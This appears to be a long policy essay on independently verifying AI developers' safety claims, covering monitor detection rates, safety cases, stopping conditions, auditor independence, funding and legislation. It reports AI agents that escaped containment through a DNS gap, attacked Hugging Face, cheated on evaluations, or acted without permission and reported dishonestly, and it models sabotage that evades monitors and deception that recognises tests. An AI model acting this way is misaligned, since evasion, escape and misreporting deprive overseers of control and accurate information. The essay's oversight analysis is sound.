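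Shared blind spots can make a large body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a company runs ten tests for a dangerous flaw, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss the flaw, the chance of missing it is at least 5 percent. A reviewer who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 500,000.

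To find out how good reviewers are, an outsider could plant errors in 40 of 100 research reports and ask the reviewers which reports they would approve. The outsider would know the right answers, as the organisers did in the blind exercise with the hidden objective. Suppose the reviewers approve 57 of the 60 sound reports and 12 of the 40 flawed ones. At those rates, if a fifth of the agents' real reports are flawed, about 7 percent of the reports the reviewers approve will be flawed. A company might accept that for minor experiments but not for the report it uses to decide whether to deploy a new model.

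Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, because people choose them. The organisers could make the test harder by having agents write the errors and keeping only those that fooled a first group of reviewers. This would imitate how training can select for mistakes that people miss.

Outsiders could also check the monitoring in Anthropic's August study. The monitoring identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and no confirmed cheat became a reported result. But this count doesn't show how many cases the monitoring missed. An outsider could read the full logs of 300 of the other 1,562 attempts, chosen at random. If none of the 300 contained cheating, the rate among the 1,562 would probably be below 1 percent, or at most about 16 missed cases. This assumes that the outsider would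 recognise cheating in the logs.

### Replicating results on reserved compute

Outsiders can repeat much of this research without asking Anthropic. The researchers published their code for both studies, and the small models are open to anyone. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also comes with code for an earlier agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Training 1,601 models for half an hour each takes only about 800 GPU-hours. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 per failure. Scoring the models would add to the cost, but a university group could probably afford it.

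Reserved compute becomes more useful when outsiders want to try the methods on larger models. Suppose a company with 100,000 GPUs offers outsiders enough compute for ten replications of 5,000 GPU-hours each. Together, the replications would use about 0.3 percent of the 16.8 million GPU-hours the company has in a week.

Testing a method by training a large model would take far more compute. The table assumes that each training run uses 20,000 GPUs for six weeks, and that a fair comparison needs one run with the safety method and one without it.

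| Test | GPU-hours | Share of one week's compute |
|---|---|---|
| One replication | 5,000 | 0.03% |
| Ten replications | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| A branch from a large run, using 2% of its compute | About 400,000 | 2.4% |
| Two complete large runs | About 40 million | 240% |

Two complete runs would occupy the company's entire fleet for almost two and a half weeks, and few companies would agree to that for an outsider's experiment. It would be more realistic to branch from the company's own run. The company trains its model as planned and saves a checkpoint near the end. The outsiders then continue training from a copy, using the method they want to test, and compare the result with the company's model. This would show whether the method works late in training, but not whether it would have worked from the start. The outsiders would need access to the unreleased checkpoint as well as the GPU-hours.

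If the outsiders can run ten small replications, they might use four to repeat the published results, three to test models from other developers, and three to look for failures. To look for failures, they could train deception out of a model, train it with reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, and see whether the deception returned. That would be a small version of the check Chen and colleagues left out. The outsiders should write down in advance what would count as a success and publish all ten results, since a company could otherwise cite only the successes.

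Ten successful replications are weak evidence that a method is reliable. A method that works in only 74 percent of settings would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. One failure can be more informative, particularly if the outsiders work out its cause and can predict where the method will fail next. A small pool of compute is therefore probably better used to search for failures than to repeat successes, which the company already has strong reasons to look for.

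### Whether safety work keeps pace

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. If each trial needed eight GPUs for three days, 150 trials would take 86,400 GPU-hours instead of 75. Five agents each running one trial at a time would need 90 days instead of 15 hours, and by then the company might have replaced the model they were trying to fix.

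One way to measure whether safety fixes keep pace with new models is to record how long the company takes to fix each newly discovered failure, counting a fix only if it holds up on an unseen test. Suppose the typical repair time rises from 40 to 70 days while the time between new models falls from 90 to 60. The company would then be starting on new models before it had fixed the problems in the old ones. A company that stops looking for failures will have none to fix, so an outsider would also need to know how much effort went into the search.

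Measuring capabilities for such a comparison is also difficult. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

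A plan can become outdated without anyone making a mistake if one of its assumptions stops being true. Many companies rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch it misbehaving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This matters for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI relies on monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

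To see how much a fall in monitorability could matter, suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts when the model writes out its plan and 60 percent when it doesn't. If an older model writes out its plan in 90 percent of attempts, the monitor misses 8.5 percent of them. If a newer model does so only half the time, the monitor misses 22.5 percent. The company could run the same monitor on both models and follow its procedures perfectly, yet more than twice as much sabotage would get through.

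A safety plan should therefore set a minimum level of monitorability and specify what the company will do if a model falls below it. OpenAI proposes something similar for the industry. Its criteria for passing the first capability limit focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Apollo's fourth claim about OpenAI's models, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, gives an outsider a chance to test the same assumption.

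### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants the argument made before training continues, which makes sense given that its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

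The proposed documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would fix faulty training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. They would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block further progress. Grading programs would not have access to a model's reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns high grades and hides what it is doing. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

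卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. Another staff member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and separately assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its procedure for pausing all affected runs. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

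An outside reviewer could test the claims in such a document. Suppose OpenAI claims in a safety case that a model cannot reach the internet during training, citing its network settings, failed escape attempts by its red team, and a lack of alerts. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses. A reviewer could ask whether the red team had ever tried that route, send a harmless request through it, and check whether the alerts depended on the same network settings. The reviewer could also write a second dissent report without worrying about promotion.

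Reviewers could also compare a series of safety cases with what happened next. If a company gave each of ten training runs a 2 percent chance of a serious incident, and three of them had one, its estimates would almost certainly be too low. If the estimates were right, three or more incidents would occur less than once in a thousand such series. This check works only if the company puts numbers in its safety cases, because reviewers can't compare a risk described only as "acceptable" with the number of incidents.

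The Indian Express points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI also describes the first work of its embedded assessors as complementing its safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if fully implemented.

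### What tests on today's models cannot show

Every test described so far uses models that people can still oversee reasonably well, but the plan has to work on models that people can't. A training method might remove deception from today's models only because they are bad at hiding it. The same method might teach a much stronger model to hide deception better, and the scores would look just as good.

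Researchers can't settle this question by giving a much stronger model the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Bowkis and colleagues point out that other sciences have often corrected their mistakes by trial and error. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments helped correct this. But if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may discover the mistake only after deploying the model.

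Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Suppose a model behaves badly in 4 percent of ordinary situations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, researchers who run 1,000 will see about four cases of bad behaviour instead of 40. A more capable successor that recognised 99 percent would probably show none or one, and the company might conclude that its alignment training had worked.

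Recent experience gives the objection some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model that could work on a task for a long time, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which it was meant to replace. It was less honest about what it had done and would continue with tasks without asking permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. If alignment can get worse between two closely related models, a company can't assume that it will carry over to a much stronger one.

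### Staged tests and stopping conditions

The usual reply is that the company only has to show that the next step is safe enough, and stop if it can't, without proving today that the plan will work on a far more powerful model. OpenAI did a version of this in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gathered evidence from smaller ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

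A useful stopping condition is specific enough that an outsider can tell when the company has met it. A company might commit to pausing a run if its monitor catches fewer than 90 of 100 new sabotage attempts, or if the model recognises more than a fifth of its tests as tests. It should set these numbers before the run starts, because by the time results arrive, the company will have spent a lot of money and will want to continue.

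Staged testing has already caught problems. OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model, built new tests from the failures staff had seen, and then restored limited access. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. After the escape on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

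The instruction may take much longer to arrive. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore do damage for an hour before anyone used the 35-second control. The September guidelines would improve on this by having runs pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

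The reply is strongest for failures that appear gradually and leave people time to react. If a method removes 80 percent of a model's deception, then 70 percent in a model four times as large, and 60 percent in one sixteen times as large, the company can predict that it will work less well on even larger models. The reply is much weaker for sudden changes. If a model at the next size learned to recognise every test, the trend would break, and the results might appear to improve. A model that behaved well until it could prevent people from stopping it would pass every stage.

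Errors can also build up over many stages. If each safety assessment independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60 percent. Under the plan, the stages aren't independent, because each generation of agents helps assess the next. If a scheming model passed at the third stage, it would help write the assessment for the fourth.

No company has yet had to stop for long, either. OpenAI could resume after 11 days because it had a particular gap to close and knew roughly how to close it. If a company found that nobody knew how to align its next model, it might have to wait for years while its rivals carried on. According to InfoCom, OpenAI already complains that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

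An outsider can at least check how much more capable the next model is than the strongest one on which anyone has tested the method, and whether the evidence supports a jump of that size. In Anthropic's August study, the model doing the research scored two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the model it helped to align. A company that plans to rely on the same approach across a ten-point gap needs to test it across some intermediate gaps first.

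## Who can require, pay for and publish an audit

Most of these tests need something only the company can provide, such as an unreleased checkpoint or its incident logs. Outsiders with no right to see these need an invitation from the company. In 2026 the companies have mostly decided whom to invite, what to show them and how much those outsiders may publish.

### How an auditor can lose independence

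An evaluator that depends on an AI company for income may soften its report even if the company doesn't ask it to. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian imagines an auditor asking, "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a company supplies half of a small evaluator's income, and the evaluator finds that the company's agents can switch off the monitor that watches them. If the contract is up for renewal in three months, the evaluator's director may well call this an area for improvement rather than a serious failure.

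The company can also influence an audit by choosing an evaluator known for mild reports, agreeing a scope that leaves out its riskiest internal model, or allowing too little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed all this, but a reader who knew only that an outside group had tested Astra would probably overrate the test.

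Control over publication was still under negotiation in October. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee, and it cannot veto what they publish.

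An evaluator who takes no money can still feel pressure. METR and Redwood said that, when drafting and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Their disclosure shows that a company can influence a report because the evaluators hope to be invited back. A legal right of access might change that, but paying the evaluators from another source would not.

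### Who pays

Financial auditors have long had a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, including $27 million for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

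The listed company still pays its auditor, but its managers have much less control over the relationship. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor. The auditor may not keep the client's books or sell it certain other services, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It gets its money mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot cut the PCAOB's funding.

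This has not made financial audits highly reliable. PCAOB staff found that the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The staff tend to pick riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better. But the inspections at least let people see how often auditors fall short. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector, and nobody routinely checks their notes to see whether the evidence supported the report.

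The four main ways of paying for AI audits have different weaknesses.

| Source of money | Advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Funding can grow with the work | The company can choose a lenient auditor and drop a critical one | Accenture at Anthropic |
| A pooled industry fund | No single company controls an auditor's income | The companies may jointly keep the budget small or the questions narrow | A proposed AI Assessment Fund |
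| Philanthropy | The evaluator can turn down bad terms | Donors may have ties to AI companies, or may stop giving | METR |
| Government | Money can come with legal powers | Budgets and priorities change with politics | The UK's AI Security Institute |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes the pooled fund in the table. It describes philanthropic funding as too unpredictable and too small, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene its founding members and provide the first money.

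Whether such a fund protected auditors would depend on who allocated the money. If representatives of the contributing companies choose the evaluators, an evaluator who embarrasses one company may lose the goodwill of all of them, which is worse than losing one client. An independent board that assigns an evaluator to each company would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient one. Payments also need to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could leave the fund after a bad report.

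Government funding would avoid most of these conflicts, and Anthropic has said it prefers government or pooled funding in the long term. But a government may also be a customer of the companies it evaluates, or want them to beat foreign rivals, so public evaluators would need some protection from ministers as well as from companies.

### Accenture, METR and the open letter

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raised a possible conflict of interest because the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* dates that partnership to December 2025. NPR says its purpose is to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's tools, and that neither company's press release on the evaluations addressed the possible conflict.

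On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, The Standard reports, they wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also called for broad access and protection from retaliation. By October the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Reuters.

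Accenture appears to fail the letter's test on other business, but it might pass Anthropic's own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. If Anthropic spends $1 billion over five years and all of it goes to Accenture, Accenture could survive losing the work, because $200 million a year is roughly 0.3 percent of its revenue of about $70 billion.

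The letter's test is the better one here. A report that Claude is unsafe would make it harder for Accenture staff to sell Claude to clients, however small a share of the firm's revenue those sales bring in. The US rules for financial auditors likewise generally prohibit an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a client. Accenture could meet that standard by giving up either the joint group or the evaluations.

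METR's critics object to its donors and social ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned its independence because of links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The writer Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares that once belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these organisations support METR. Protos reported his claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it.

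Moskovitz says his family's Anthropic shares are entirely in its foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR says it refuses company money and also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors are not shown.

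METR has disclosed some ties to AI companies. It works in a research centre that also hosts their staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It acknowledged that free use of the companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such links are common across much of the field. People move between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the evaluators that those charities fund. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid the companies' inspectors. His criticism covers the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that released the open letter.

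Good evaluators with no such ties are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. METR's May review found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, which is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But one critical review can't show whether shared assumptions affect the questions METR asks. METR's conflict policy sets a sensible test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published all the conflicts. Some readers plainly would, and a second assessment by a university or government team with different funders would reassure them more than another disclosure.

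### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

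Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the dismissals showed the remaining staff they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and declined to discuss individual cases further. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI did not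 say whether it had told the researchers what this further breach was.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employee may have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. A company may also enforce such a policy selectively, against the people it finds most troublesome. To tell ordinary enforcement from selective enforcement, an investigator would need the messages, the policy as staff understood it, and a record of how OpenAI treated similar cases.

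Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November, which is some evidence against that fear but doesn't show that staff now feel free to talk. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said former colleagues worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If interviewees are frightened, an evaluator may hear nothing alarming and not know that fear is the reason.

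Written rules on what employees may tell an assessor would help both the company and its employees. The rules could let employees discuss any incident, test result or safety concern, but require a security check before they share code or details of a model's design. A company that later dismissed someone for talking to an assessor would have to identify the rule they broke.

### How many audits the evaluators can do

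The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed evaluators. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year.

Funding has grown faster than staff. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would pay for 142 evaluators for a year, almost three times METR's present staff. Vals AI raised $40 million. Hiring may now limit these two organisations more than funding does, though smaller groups could well be in a different position.

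Embedding auditors in companies takes many staff. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36, leaving fewer than 14 for everything else, including administration. Clubic reports that the METR team inside Anthropic keeps its work separate from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. That protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder to move people between jobs.

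Evaluators also have little control over timing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If two companies release models in the same fortnight, a small evaluator may have to choose which one to test.

### What the law requires

NPR reported in late September that no law required third-party evaluations or specified how extensive they had to be. Illinois may be an exception. The final text of the state's SB 315 would show whether it requires hiring an outside auditor, when that requirement starts and what the auditor must examine.

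| Rule | Who it covers | From when | Outside audit | Division of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Not required, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | Not required | Not required |
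| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that verify or audit AI | Signed in September 2026 | SB 813 sets up a framework for verifiers and AB 1405 a registry of auditors | No duty reported |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | Not required by the Act; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Total training compute only |

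An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require a company to include a compute share in its framework, but a company that did would risk a penalty for lying about it, which is why Dean and Larsen chose SB 53 as the first place for their disclosures.

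In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an independent audit every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The two bills he signed in September 2026 instead help establish who may do such audits, and companies may then choose to use those auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two bills.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials can use these reports to decide where to look, but the developers write them.

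The European rules come closest to giving outsiders access. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The voluntary code of practice asks for outside evaluators unless, for instance, the provider can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe. Authorities can obtain the figure for total training compute, but they couldn't work out from it how much compute the provider used for safety research, or for experiments that never became part of the model.

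### The White House Accord and the planned standards body

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, in which they promise, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord does not say how the reviews should work, as Reuters notes, so a company could keep this promise with anything from a four-day test to a four-year audit.

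The Accord may have helped bring about OpenAI's November agreements with its assessors, but OpenAI negotiated the scope of each assessment itself and could end the programme without breaking the law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If common standards led all three companies to give evaluators 20 business days and the same set of records, readers could compare the results, and evaluators could more easily refuse a worse offer.

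The danger is that the companies will choose standards they already meet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against a handful of organisations controlling oversight. Outside members with votes and a published record of the proposals the body rejected would help, but neither would oblige a fourth company to join.

### The California suit and federal law

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its testing. His first claim, under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. His second claim is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community.

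IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had worked openly to understand and fix the problem. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

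The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. A thousand violations would cost a defendant $2.5 million, which is trivial compared with OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), to change its business practices. An order to change those practices could matter far more than the penalties, particularly if the court appointed someone to check that OpenAI complied.

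The suit may also produce evidence that invited evaluators could not get. Bonta's office had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and a lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But lawsuits usually take years, much of the evidence may stay sealed, and this suit began only after an attack.

Congress could replace the state rules with federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

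The main federal proposal on audits is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the government would license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies met safety criteria. This central idea comes from Fathom, which helped draft the language. The bill was still a proposal when CNBC described it in October. OpenAI supports the provision and prefers a federal requirement to state ones. A single national rule would be simpler, but outsiders would be worse off if it overrode state laws and required less than they do.

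### Accreditation, protection and disclosure

Licensing would let a regulator exclude evaluators who lacked the skills, had serious conflicts of interest or could not keep secrets. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), its AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should expect from outside evaluators. A registry that anyone can join is weaker than licensing, but it lets the public see who is doing the evaluations.

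A licence alone would not stop companies from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A regulator could reinspect a sample of audits, as the PCAOB does, and suspend an evaluator's licence if it found that the evaluator had approved a monitor without looking at its logs. The regulator could also assign evaluators at random from a qualified list. This would remove the reward for leniency, but it might send a biology specialist to audit a data centre.

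A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards without a contract may break the company's terms of use and lose their account, or fear a lawsuit. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to protect good-faith research legally and technically. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers wording that developers can adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. These protections are inexpensive and would allow more people to test models, but they don't give anyone access to internal records.

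Employees who report safety risks still lack full legal protection. In a 2024 letter, current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). SB 53 has since closed part of that gap by protecting staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

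That protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, so an engineer who took the same concern to an embedded METR evaluator could not rely on that protection. Lawmakers could extend it to reports made to licensed auditors. They could also protect auditors themselves, for instance by letting them report an unresolved danger to a regulator without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

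Mandatory disclosure would be the easiest of these reforms to start with. A law could require a company to publish one page for each audit, stating who paid, who chose the evaluator, how many days the work took, which requests the company refused, and whether it redacted anything that affected the conclusions. AEF-1 already includes questions for evaluators about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The same law could require a quarterly table of compute by purpose. These disclosures would not require any new auditors, although someone would eventually have to check that the page was accurate.

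### The case against mandatory audits

Cost, the most obvious objection to audits, is a weak one for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just reaches SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, even a $300,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 6 percent. Congress addressed the same problem in financial regulation in 2010, when it exempted smaller listed companies from one of the most expensive Sarbanes-Oxley checks. An AI law could also exempt small companies, but it would need another way to catch one with a very dangerous model.

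Delay may hurt a large developer more than fees. Twenty business days is a long wait when rivals release models every few weeks, and a rule that applied in only one country would favour developers elsewhere. Continuous auditing would reduce the delay, because an embedded team could do most of its work before the model was finished. A law could also let developers release a model before the audit ended, while preserving the power to withdraw it later. That would be reasonable for minor updates, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

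Security is a more serious objection to a mandate, which would put outsiders inside every covered company, including some that had never chosen to trust an evaluator. One careless or corrupt auditor might expose the weights of a very capable model. Reviewing material on the company's premises reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The risk should be weighed against that of having no outside check, since an auditor might also discover that hundreds of employees can already copy the weights.

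Audits required by law could also become box-ticking. The science of evaluation is young, and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If lawmakers wrote today's tests into a statute, companies would learn to pass them, and auditors would keep running them after they had stopped being informative. A better law would specify the question to be answered, such as whether the company can detect an agent that evades its monitor, and let a regulator revise the methods every year. This would give the regulator a lot of discretion, and companies may dislike that as much as a checklist.

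*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, written by someone who fears that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, argues that outside evaluation, the AI safety community's flagship project, has ended up helping AI companies. An audit can have that effect if a company uses a narrow, favourable finding to reassure people about a much larger danger. Auditors can limit this by stating what they did not examine, but they can't stop a politician or customer from reading only the first line. A law that requires audits without specifying the consequences of a bad result would make the problem worse, because the company could comply fully and release the model anyway.

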